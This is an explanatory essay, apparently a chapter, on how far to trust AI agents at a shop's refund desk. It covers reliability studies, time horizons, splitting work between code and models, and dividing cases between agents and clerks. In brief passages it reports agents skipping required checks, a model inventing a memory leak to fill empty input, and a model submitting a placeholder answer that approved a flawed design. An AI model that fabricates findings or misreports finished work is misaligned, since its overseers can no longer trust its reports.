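Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The group also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

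Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Giving constant failure the top score suits the purpose, because a shop can plan around an agent that always fails at something.

Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed when they repeated a task they had solved before. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness and how well agents' stated confidence matched their results) improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. As GAIA's tasks got harder, some agents became steadily less consistent and others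 steadily more consistent. A shop therefore can't assume that withholding the hard cases will remove the erratic behaviour.

This is fairly good evidence that real agents resemble the erratic one more than a designer would like, but it is not conclusive, because 26 tasks is a small sample and each benchmark used a single harness. The group also turned off random sampling in the models that allow it, which they note may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. They conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

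More encouragingly for scoping, the most common way for any of the models to break the rules on τ-bench was to charge or refund an incorrect amount. A shop can anticipate this kind of failure and take the arithmetic away from the agent.

Other failures have a common cause but no visible warning. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts retailer. The best model of December 2025 failed about 40% of them. Current models are stronger, so the pattern of failures is now more useful than the rate. Weaker models mostly passed the wrong values to tools or planned badly, while stronger ones mostly failed at common-sense inference.

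In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets under "other" that belonged under "returns". A parent had written that their son used their card without permission, that the package had since arrived, and that they needed a refund. GPT-5 retrieved the ticket but did not move it, although a customer who has the goods and wants the money back is making a return. Ritchie and colleagues could classify this as a common-sense failure after reading the whole record. A filter that sees only the incoming message would have trouble predicting the failure, because nothing in the parent's message marks it as a hard case. So although the failures are concentrated in the common-sense category, a shop can't use that category for routing.

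### Drawing the line by length

A team might instead limit an agent to short tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to finish it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by the research group Epoch AI, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time.

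In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

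An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use to a refund desk. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 is an old model now, but its figures show how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

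On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h*/*t*)ᵇ, where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets the steepness. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, and an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* is about 0.81. A 98% success rate means odds of 49 to 1, which puts GPT-5's 98% horizon at about 70 seconds. By this calculation, a model that could complete two-hour tasks half the time was reliable enough for a ten-step workflow only if each step took little more than a minute.

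The 70-second figure is unreliable because the curve is doubtful for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new estimates, difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A clerk might settle an ordinary refund in five or ten minutes, which is within that range, so we can tell very little from the job's length about whether an agent can do it.

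The horizons also depend on how they are calculated. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the horizon for any one model, but a manager needs that horizon to set a limit in minutes.

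### Drawing the line by kind of work

The kind of work is probably a better basis than its length for deciding what to give an agent, since a manager usually knows the kind before the agent begins. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers unusually direct evidence because it covers actual jobs that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

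A team that gave its agents equal numbers of both jobs would see an average success rate of 52%, which is far from the rate for either job. If the team stopped assigning the serving code, its success rate would rise to 79%. More than one monitoring job in five would still fail, though, and the published rates don't show whether those failures share some narrower feature or are scattered. Dividing tasks by kind of work makes these agents' failures more predictable, but not as predictable as those of the agent that fails only on gifts.

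OpenAI also compared tasks by length. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The company warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise may not come only from better agents. The rates also depend on what counts as success. The newsletter The Rundown AI noted that in OpenAI's previous report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene, and the success charts left out uncertain outcomes.

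The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of jobs. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

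In late 2025, managers had good evidence for keeping such projects away from agents. Thirteen months later, the best score was more than sixteen times higher, at 41.3%. A client who gives an agent a project is still more likely than not to get something worse than a professional's work, and can't work out from the overall rate which projects are promising.

### Why scores transfer badly to a workplace

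In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares benchmark results with the new figures from inside AI companies. He estimates that METR's benchmark implies time horizons, at 80% success, that are 33 times as long as OpenAI's agents achieve on internal work and 41 times as long as Google's agents achieve. The comparison is rough because Naam had to convert scores on other tests into hours on METR's scale, but it would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 for either gap to disappear.

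Benchmark tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which probably explains part of the gap. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that all the tasks in its main suite were self-contained and that none involved several rounds of exchange with a person. Handling a refund claim often consists mostly of such exchanges, because the customer may forget the order number, send the wrong photograph or change their account of what happened. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had already reported much lower success on messier tasks. METR's November update included some work that calls for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

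Benchmarks also favour certain occupations. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks to US occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. Management work is 88% digital by their estimate, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve it. They suspect that developers prefer fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. If so, published scores will tend to come from the kinds of work that agents are easiest to train for, and a shop that uses those scores to predict how well an agent will handle disputes about broken vases will expect too much.

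Inputs vary even when the task is familiar. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents mostly coped with failing tools and altered data formats, but many had trouble when the same instruction was reworded. Ritchie and colleagues saw three models search a product database for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the retailer had stored as "VortexLabs". The search returned nothing, and the models reported that the shop didn't carry the customer's graphics cards. Stronger models tried another search, a difference that a benchmark with tidier records would not have shown.

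A score can also be too low because the benchmark contains errors. Of the 50 airline tasks originally in τ-bench, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every agent's accuracy rose after the faulty tasks were removed.

Finally, a score measures a model and its harness together. ZTE kept the same model and changed the harness, adding a check at the end of each activity, a limited number of retries, and better access to the company's technical knowledge. On 120 test cases, the share the agent finished unattended rose from 50% to 100%, and the time per case fell from 440 minutes to 159. ZTE was testing its own product and changed the checks and the knowledge supply together, so another company shouldn't expect the same gain. Wang and colleagues at ZTE also cite a study in which one model's compliance with rules differed by 11.5 percentage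 points depending on the harness. Small settings can matter too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 did better on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, after two settings were changed to let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history.

People can be misled by their own system's results if it records a pass without checking anything. In ZTE's old harness, seven of the twelve review-rule files turned out to be empty, and the software treated an empty file as a pass.

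### Testing on the shop's own cases

A shop can avoid much of this by testing the agent on its own past messages, in the harness it intends to use, but it may need more messages than it expects. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.5% would still get through 120 cases without an error about one time in twenty, so even ZTE's perfect score doesn't rule out a failure rate that high. As a rule of thumb, a run of *n* cases without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*. To show that an agent fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary claims, the shop needs to see it handle about 300 of them without a mistake.

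The shop needs another 300 cases for each further kind of claim it wants to clear separately. Ten narrow categories would take 3,000 cases, which a small shop may not have, so the supply of cases limits how finely anyone can scope an agent on evidence. Running 30 cases ten times each shows whether the agent is erratic on those 30, but it shows very little about how the agent will handle the next customer's message, so it can't replace testing on 300 different cases.

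The categories also have to use only what the shop knows when a message arrives, such as the price, the courier or the gift flag. Looking for what the failures have in common is a reasonable way to find a candidate category, but the shop should then test it on fresh cases, because anyone who looks long enough at forty failures will find a pattern.

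## Which steps should be left to ordinary code?

Code should count the days since a delivery, and a shop can decide that without 300 test cases. Most steps at the refund desk are less clear-cut, because they mix a rule with some reading or judgement. Researchers began dividing such work between models and programs when language models were still bad at arithmetic.

### From sums to scripts

Early language models often set up a problem correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *PAL* ("program-aided language models"). Their model translated a word problem into a short Python program, and an ordinary interpreter ran the program to get the answer. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into its own text. Unlike PAL, which always left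 the calculation to a program, Toolformer let the model choose when to call a tool.

Models now write programs that operate other software as well as programs that do arithmetic. *ProgAgent* (2026) contrasts two ways for a model to operate software. In direct tool calling, the model requests a call, reads the result and requests the next one, and every result stays in its working context. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools. The program can include loops and error handling, and it keeps intermediate results in its own variables. If the shop has to look up 100 orders after a courier's lorry overturns, an agent could make 100 separate requests or write one program that loops through the orders.

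*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with direct tool calls on 309 benchmark tasks, using 14 models. Scripts did at least as well as direct calls for 11 of the models. The other three, all from OpenAI, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with scripts because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python could not run. In a separate test with many independent calls, Claude Sonnet 5 began to omit some at around 70 when calling tools directly, but its scripts made all 100. The tools were stand-ins that contacted no real service, so the comparison shows whether models requested the right calls, but not how well they would handle the results.

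The model still determines what the script does. If it writes a loop that misses the last order, the computer will run the loop as written and skip that order.

### Who controls the order of the steps?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that a program should control the order of the steps and call the model only where a step needs reasoning or writing. Looping, branching and sequencing must happen exactly as specified, while summarising a text or judging a claim has no single correct output. Their example is fetching eight web pages and summarising each. A loop in code visits all eight, but a model running the loop samples each next action, so it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early.

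An agent can ignore an instruction in its prompt to run a mandatory check or stay within a refund limit, but code can enforce both. One of the group's agents had a long list of rules for adding features to software. The group reports that agents tend to drop procedural rules first, such as running a checking program before saving the work, because following them requires keeping track of progress through the task.

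Qi and colleagues think the usual remedies are inadequate. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format guarantees a well-formed choice, but that choice may still be wrong. If the model is asked to plan first, it still has to sample the plan. A stronger model makes fewer errors per decision, but the errors still compound over a long task. They call the failure "structural rather than a limitation of model capability". They accept that a model may be better than code at directing open-ended work, such as research with no known stages.

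Their own test used an agent that operates a computer through its screen. On three parts of the OSWorld benchmark, it completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The agent's underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps when it ran without their program, and the best rival system completed 80.4%. These results only modestly support the general argument, because the group built their agent for those three areas and took the rivals' scores from a public leaderboard. Their design also changed what information the model saw at each step, so control of the steps may not explain the whole gain.

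### How much depends on the model?

Part of the structural claim is true by definition, because a better model is more likely to run a check but still can't guarantee it. Code can guarantee the check because somebody has fixed the rule in advance and left the model no choice about it. Removing random sampling wouldn't give a model the same guarantee, since a model that always picked the most likely next word could still skip the same check on every run. But the guarantee may be worth very little if a model would skip the check only once in ten million refunds, because a shop would have larger problems.

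Stating rules in a prompt worked less well than enforcing them in code when Qiu and colleagues compared the two on travel planning. Their system uses code to enforce rules such as returning to the city of departure. For comparison, they wrote out all the rules in plain language and added them to the prompts of three rival agents that used the same model. On 100 tasks, their system scored 37.2 for satisfying the rules, and the best rival scored 24.5. The direction of this gap is more trustworthy than its size, because the system's results in the main experiment imply a score of about 71 on the same scale.

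The coded system's advantage also depended on the model. It led the strongest rival design by 17.6 points with Claude Sonnet 4 but by only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that the rival's weakness was at least partly a matter of model capability. One rule was that a traveller should not visit the same restaurant twice. In 1,000 plans, a simple agent broke it 156 times and the strongest rival 20 times. An explicit hint in the prompt reduced the rival's count to 2, and code reduced it to 0. The difference between 2 and 0 would matter little to most travellers, but it might matter to a shop if the rule were against paying the same refund twice.

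A cleaner comparison comes from Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*. They had models translate programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. The models, prompts and tools stayed the same, and only control of the steps changed:

| Model | Test cases matched, code in control | Test cases matched, model in control | Fully successful runs, code in control | Fully successful runs, model in control |
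|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The worst runs were also slightly better with code in control, and the system used up to 3.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that model suppliers charge for) when a model was in control. But the model-controlled runs more often ended with a program that passed every test. One plausible reason is that a model could try a different repair after a failure, while the fixed program had to follow its usual sequence. These differences in accuracy are all small, and they don't suggest that putting a model in control makes the results much worse.

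The case for code is strongest where skipping a step once can do serious damage and a check is easy to write. Qiu and colleagues give an example from Alibaba, where engineers diagnosing a server that has run out of memory may copy its memory to a file. Copying freezes the server briefly, which customers notice if it is still handling their requests. The company had about six such incidents a quarter. It then changed the program to block copying until the server had stopped taking traffic, and the incidents fell to zero. The case for using code to set the order in which an agent investigates a fault is weaker, because the freedom to change course may help.

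### When the rules and facts are ready

Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, tested language models and a rule program on reviews of company projects. Before a large company buys or builds software, specialists review the plan at a series of checkpoints, or gates. At the legal gate, for example, the reviewer checks whether the supplier has signed a data-processing agreement. Canale's benchmark, DGF-Bench, contains 300 synthetic projects, 100 each for buying a product, connecting systems and building an application. The first two kinds pass through six gates each and the third through five, for a total of 1,700 reviews.

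At each gate, the reviewer chooses one of five decisions, from approval to refusal. It also lists the problems and the actions needed, quotes its evidence, and records whether it had authority for the decision. A gate counts as passed only if every part is correct, and a route counts only if the project passes every gate on it. The table gives the results from September 2026. The last column shows how many routes each model would have passed if its errors at different gates were independent.

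| Reviewer | Correct decisions | Gates passed | Whole routes passed | Routes expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 94.98% | 76.92% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.1% | 83.29% | 42.33% | 34% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 74.18% | 24.67% | 18% |
| Rule program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The expected figures are a model's pass rates at the gates on each route, multiplied together and then averaged over the three kinds of route. All three models did better than expected, so their failures fell on the same projects somewhat more often than chance would predict. This may be because the last gate draws on the earlier reviews, so a mistake can carry over. The clustering is modest, though, and a manager who had seen only Luna's 83% would still be surprised by 42%. The models were also inconsistent when each reviewed 15 of the projects three more times: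 Gemini passed all three times on 9 projects, Luna on 3 and DeepSeek on none.

Most of the failures concerned evidence. Gemini made the right decision at every gate, and all 85 of its failures came from how it quoted its sources. In one review, it correctly reported that a required component was missing but gave the two relevant values in the opposite order from the record. When Canale accepted harmless differences of this kind, Gemini's success rate for whole routes rose to 95%, but Luna's rose only to 48% and DeepSeek's to 28%. A program can easily copy a value out of a record, so Canale recommends that software attach the quotations.

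Only two approvals were wrong. Luna approved a project that had no data-processing agreement. DeepSeek approved a design with conflicting network addresses because it submitted a placeholder answer when it had to finish.

The rule program passed all 1,700 gates under conditions that strongly favoured code. Canale supplied the rules in executable form and the facts in a structured record, which included, for example, a field marking the operating manual as a draft. The same rules also determined the correct answers, so a program that applied them to those facts could hardly fail. The program never had to find anything in a contract or an email. Canale proposes an experiment in which agents would have to recover the facts from documents, but has not run it.

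The result shows that an organisation with a clear rule and reliable facts in a fixed format gains little by paying a model to apply the rule, though it doesn't show that code could review a real project. Gemini's main set of reviews cost about $72 in model fees. The rule program incurred none, although somebody had to write it and prepare its inputs.

### When the agent chooses whether to use a tool

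A team could instead leave the agent in charge and give it exact tools, as in Toolformer. This works only if the agent calls them at the right times. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate three considerations:

- Need: the model cannot reach an acceptable score on the case without the tool.
- Utility: the model's score with the tool, minus its score without it.
- Affordability: whether the gain justifies the cost of the call.

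On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.9 without a tool can gain at most 0.1 from using one. A model that scores lower has more room to improve, but it may not do so, because the tool may return something useless or the model may misuse the result. If only *K* calls are allowed, the best policy is to use them on the *K* cases with the largest gains.

Wu and colleagues had seven models describe 500 people, places and other subjects, with web search available. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Choosing the better option for each subject in hindsight would have scored 0.94, with searches in 39% of cases. GPT-5.5 searched in 32%, so it searched about as often as it should have, but often in the wrong cases. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably chance, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between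 runs and the hindsight score always uses the better one.

Other models made more obvious mistakes. A model from Mistral never chose to search and scored 0.70, but would have scored 0.83 if it had been required to search. However, when GPT-OSS-120B had to search every time, it gave worse answers to 48 of the 150 questions it had answered well without help.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found a similar pattern in school mathematics. They divided the problems into those a model usually solved unaided and those it usually failed. When six leading models could choose to use tools, their average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the hard ones. The sorting probably accounts for part of both changes, because on another attempt a model will tend to do slightly worse on problems chosen for its earlier successes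 and slightly better on those chosen for its failures. Some models also made the opposite mistake, often failing to call a tool on problems they could almost never solve alone.

Zeng and colleagues trace some of the overuse to training that rewards only a correct final answer and so doesn't penalize needless tool calls. When they also rewarded efficient tool use, one smaller model made 67% fewer calls with no loss of accuracy.

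Telling an agent to call tools less often is a cruder remedy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built tasks around three reasons for needing a tool: a calculation is too large, the model lacks a fact, or a procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. When they told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models dropped necessary calls along with needless ones. For one small model, cutting an average of one call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

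The paper's title refers to another finding, that a simple classifier could predict from a model's internal state whether the model needed a tool. Using this signal to steer the models reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. But a shop that rents a model through a supplier usually can't access its internal state.

Telling an agent to "use the calculator when you need it" is a poor way to hand arithmetic to code. If every refund needs a day count, the harness should run the count every time and give the agent the result. Letting the agent decide whether to make a call is more useful when the call's value varies, as with asking the courier for more detailed notes.

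### Tighter instructions as a halfway measure

A team that hasn't programmed a step can still specify it more exactly. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) wrote a loose and a tight version of each of 12 office tasks and gave both to an agent that used GPT-4o, now an old model. One task was to compare the beneficiaries' shares of a trust in the client database with those in the legal deed. The loose version named the files and asked for a table of discrepancies. The tight version also set out the steps, told the agent to use the local copies, and required it to upload the result.

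With tight instructions, the agent passed 34 of 49 checks (69.4%), compared with 24 (49.0%) with loose ones. It completed 4 tasks instead of 2, and the average cost fell slightly. Nearly all the gain came from data analysis tasks, where the pass rate rose from about 57% to 82%. On tasks that required coordinating several systems, such as arranging a meeting, the pass rate stayed at about 35%.

The experiment covered only twelve tasks, and some of the improvement came from telling the agent where to find its files. Among the remaining failures, the agent used the wrong kind of request to upload files, and some of its chat messages never went out. A programmer could write a fixed function for either job, so adding more instructions was probably the wrong remedy.

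### How code goes wrong

Code enforces only the rules that someone has written. In 1,000 tasks, the travel planner built by Qiu and colleagues broke commonsense rules 11 times, compared with 275 times for its strongest rival. But it broke the traveller's explicit requirements, such as the budget, 336 times, more than the rival's 265. The group had concentrated on the commonsense rules and had not written enough checks for the explicit requirements.

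Writing rules as code can also reveal contradictions between them. The group tracked 53 workflows that people and agents had turned into programs together. More than 90% worked within five rounds of revision. Some of the others contained contradictory business rules, and the people responsible had to settle the conflict before anyone could program the workflow. This delay is useful because an agent given contradictory instructions might follow one of them without telling anyone.

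Some inputs fit none of the rules. Alibaba's system for analysing Android crashes had no procedure for one type of crash, so it stopped and reported that it had found none. In a related system for memory faults, the group removed a check for missing data as an experiment. The program then passed an empty analysis to the model, which invented a memory leak to explain it. Without the check, the fixed sequence of steps did not prevent this error.

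Code can also receive the wrong facts. Suppose a customer writes, "It came on the 3rd but I only opened it on the 30th", and an agent records the 30th as the delivery date. The program will count the days correctly, but from the wrong date. If misreadings like this change the outcome in 3 of every 100 cases, the shop can't get more than 97 right by improving the day count. The shop would do better to take the date from the courier's record.

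Sometimes the evidence a reviewer sees lacks the deciding fact. Canale constructed two versions of a project with identical text in all 26 of their Word documents. A separate data file showed a different result for the supplier check in each version, so the first deserved approval and the second needed more work. No program, model or person could reliably judge both versions correctly from the Word documents alone. The reviewer needs either the data file or permission to answer that information is missing.

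### A test for each step

These findings suggest five questions to ask about any step, in this order:

1. Can somebody write a rule that would lead any two clerks with the same facts to the same answer?
2. Does a reliable record already contain those facts, or must somebody extract them from a message or photograph?
3. Must the step happen every time, or always before some other step?
4. If code cannot do the step, can it at least check the result?
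5. What happens when a case fits none of the rules?

If the first two answers are yes, code should do the step. If the third is yes, code should enforce the timing, even when an agent or a person does the work.

Reading the customer's message fails the first question because nobody can list every way of describing a broken vase, so the agent reads it. Code can then confirm that the order number exists and belongs to this customer, and that the complaint has one of the permitted labels. If the number is wrong, the desk asks the customer for it again. Looking up the order passes the first two questions, so the harness should do it as soon as it has a valid number, without waiting for the agent to request it.

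Code should apply only part of the refund policy. It counts the days from the courier's delivery date and decides the cases that the dates settle. After 30 days, the refund depends on whether the goods arrived broken, and the evidence for that is the customer's message and perhaps a photograph. The agent can record what the customer alleges, but code should not treat the allegation as established. If the courier has no delivery date, the code should send the claim to a named queue with the reason attached, without approving or refusing it.

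Judging disputed damage fails the first two questions, so an agent or a person has to do it. Code can still make sure that the photographs and the courier's notes are in the file before anyone decides.

Ordinary code should handle payment. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gives three rules that software can check for such actions: read the current state before changing it, never repeat an action that is unsafe to repeat, and get confirmation before doing anything destructive. The payment function should therefore look for an earlier refund on the same order, refuse to pay twice, and never refund more than the customer paid. These checks would stop a second refund when a husband and wife write separately about the same parcel. If a refund would also cancel a replacement the customer is expecting, the program should ask the customer first.

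The agent can write the letter, since no rule covers every case. Code should fill in the decision and the amount from the payment record, and send the letter only after the payment has gone through. This prevents false promises of payment, though the letter could still be tactless.

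## How should cases be divided between an agent and people?

After code has decided the refund claims that dates and records settle, the shop can divide the claims that still need judgement between an agent and a clerk. Suppose one customer sends a sharp photograph of a broken vase, and another reports receiving an empty box instead of a phone for the third time this year. The agent may be more accurate on the first claim and the clerk on the second, even though both claims are at the same step of the workflow.

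In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) treated dividing cases between an algorithm and human experts as an optimisation problem. They objected to the usual comparison of an algorithm's average error with an expert's, because it assumes that an organisation must automate every case or none.

### The allocation formula

Their framework uses these symbols:

- *U* is the set of all cases, and *x* is any one of them.
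- *S* is the set of cases that the machine decides alone.
- *T* is the set of remaining cases, which people decide.
- *g*(*x*) is the machine's expected error on case *x*.
- *f*(*x*, *k*) is people's expected error on case *x* if they spend *k* units of effort on it. A unit could be ten minutes of work or one more person's opinion.
- *k*ₓ is the effort that the organisation chooses to spend on case *x*.
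- *B* is the total human effort it has available.

The organisation then chooses *S*, *T* and every *k*ₓ so as to

minimise [ Σ *g*(*x*) over the cases in *S* ] + [ Σ *f*(*x*, *k*ₓ) over the cases in *T* ],

while keeping the sum of all the *k*ₓ at or below *B*. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a machine with an 8% chance of getting a case wrong has an expected error of 0.08 on it. The whole expression is then the expected number of wrong decisions.

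Choosing a separate amount of effort for every case is difficult, so Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by having people spend the same amount on each case they handle. If people handled all *N* cases, they could spend *c* units of effort on each, so the total effort available is *B* = *cN*. If the machine takes a share α of the cases, people keep a share β = 1 − α and can spend *c*/β units on each. For example, automating half the cases doubles the effort available for each of the others.

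To see which cases people should keep, start with the machine deciding everything. The expected error is the sum of *g*(*x*) over *S* plus the sum of *g*(*x*) over *T*. Now give the cases in *T* to people. Nothing changes in *S*, and the total changes by the sum, over *T*, of

τ(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *c*/β) − *g*(*x*).

The triage score is the expected human error on a case minus the expected machine error. For a given α, the total is smallest when the machine gets the cases with the highest scores and people get the rest. The organisation can rank its cases by score, try several values of α and keep the one that gives the smallest total.

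Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that dividing cases by a cut-off on the difference between model error and human error gives the lowest expected error for any given model and any limit on the share of cases that people can take. They also showed that the estimate of human error has to reflect disagreement between people. If six clerks out of ten would rightly refuse a claim, a clerk picked at random is wrong 40% of the time, even though the majority is right.

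### A day of 1,000 claims

Suppose the shop has 1,000 claims to judge in a day. The error rates in this invented example are for a single decision on each claim, made by either the agent or a clerk.

| Kind of claim | Number | Agent's error rate | Clerk's error rate | Triage score (percentage points) | Errors if the agent decides | Errors if clerks decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 1% | 2% | +1 | 7 | 14 |
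| Disputed damage | 200 | 8% | 4% | −4 | 16 | 8 |
| Suspected fraud | 100 | 30% | 10% | −20 | 30 | 10 |
| All claims | 1,000 | | | | 53 | 32 |

The agent alone makes 53 errors and clerks alone make 32. If the agent takes the routine claims and clerks take the rest, the shop can expect 7 + 8 + 10 = 25 errors. The agent is much less accurate overall, but the shop still does best by giving it most of the claims. This again follows the literal rule from the Fitts list, applied to kinds of case instead of steps.

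The scores also show which claims clerks should take when their time is limited. If they can handle only 100 claims, they should take the suspected fraud, which lowers the total from 53 errors to 33. If they can handle 300, they should also take the disputes, which lowers the total to 25. After that, every 100 routine claims they take from the agent add one error.

Improving the agent's average score may not improve the combined result. A new model that halved the agent's errors on fraud claims would reduce its total from 53 errors to 38, but the best division would still produce 25, because clerks would still decide those claims. Okati and colleagues argue that a model trained to handle every case may be the wrong one once people take some of the cases, since part of its training went into cases it will never decide.

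### An early result from eye medicine

Raghu and colleagues tested their framework on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness and that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. The important decision is whether a patient needs a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph separately, and a panel had then discussed it and agreed on the correct grade. Individual doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs. An algorithm that decided every case made errors on about 4%, and the best division of cases between the algorithm and doctors reduced this to about 3.5%. The algorithm is from 2019, so its accuracy is out of date, but the reasons for the improvement still apply.

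Part of the improvement came from the algorithm's uneven performance. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate on a small group was far above its average. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to make an error on about 5% of images, and an organisation that looked only at the averages would have automated those too.

The rest came from the time this freed for doctors, which let more of them look at each image the algorithm hadn't taken. The refund example leaves this out because it keeps clerks' error rates fixed. If clerks no longer handle 700 routine claims, three of them can judge each of the remaining 300, which takes 900 decisions instead of 1,000. If they decide by majority vote and their mistakes are unrelated, their error rate would fall from 4% to about 0.5% on disputes and from 10% to 2.8% on fraud. The shop would then expect about 11 errors a day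 instead of 25. Real clerks would do less well, since three people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake.

Dividing cases this way depends on predicting errors before anyone knows the right answer. Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict where doctors would disagree and another to predict where the algorithm would be wrong. They also tried a simpler measure, *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability of disease that the algorithm reports. This measure is highest when *m* is 0.5 and falls to zero when *m* is 0 or 1. Even this gave better results than doctors alone or the algorithm alone. Ranking the images by the true difference between the doctors' and the algorithm's error rates worked much better than either method, but no hospital could know that difference in advance. They suggested that predicting errors better might now help more than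 slightly improving diagnosis.

An organisation without such predictions can use an average for each kind of task, as the refund example does. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) sorted users' requests into 30 types by meaning and calculated how often each language model won a comparison on each type. These profiles are for choosing between models, and an answer can win a comparison and still be wrong, so a shop would have to measure its own error rates for the agent and the clerks.

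### When the agent's errors cost more

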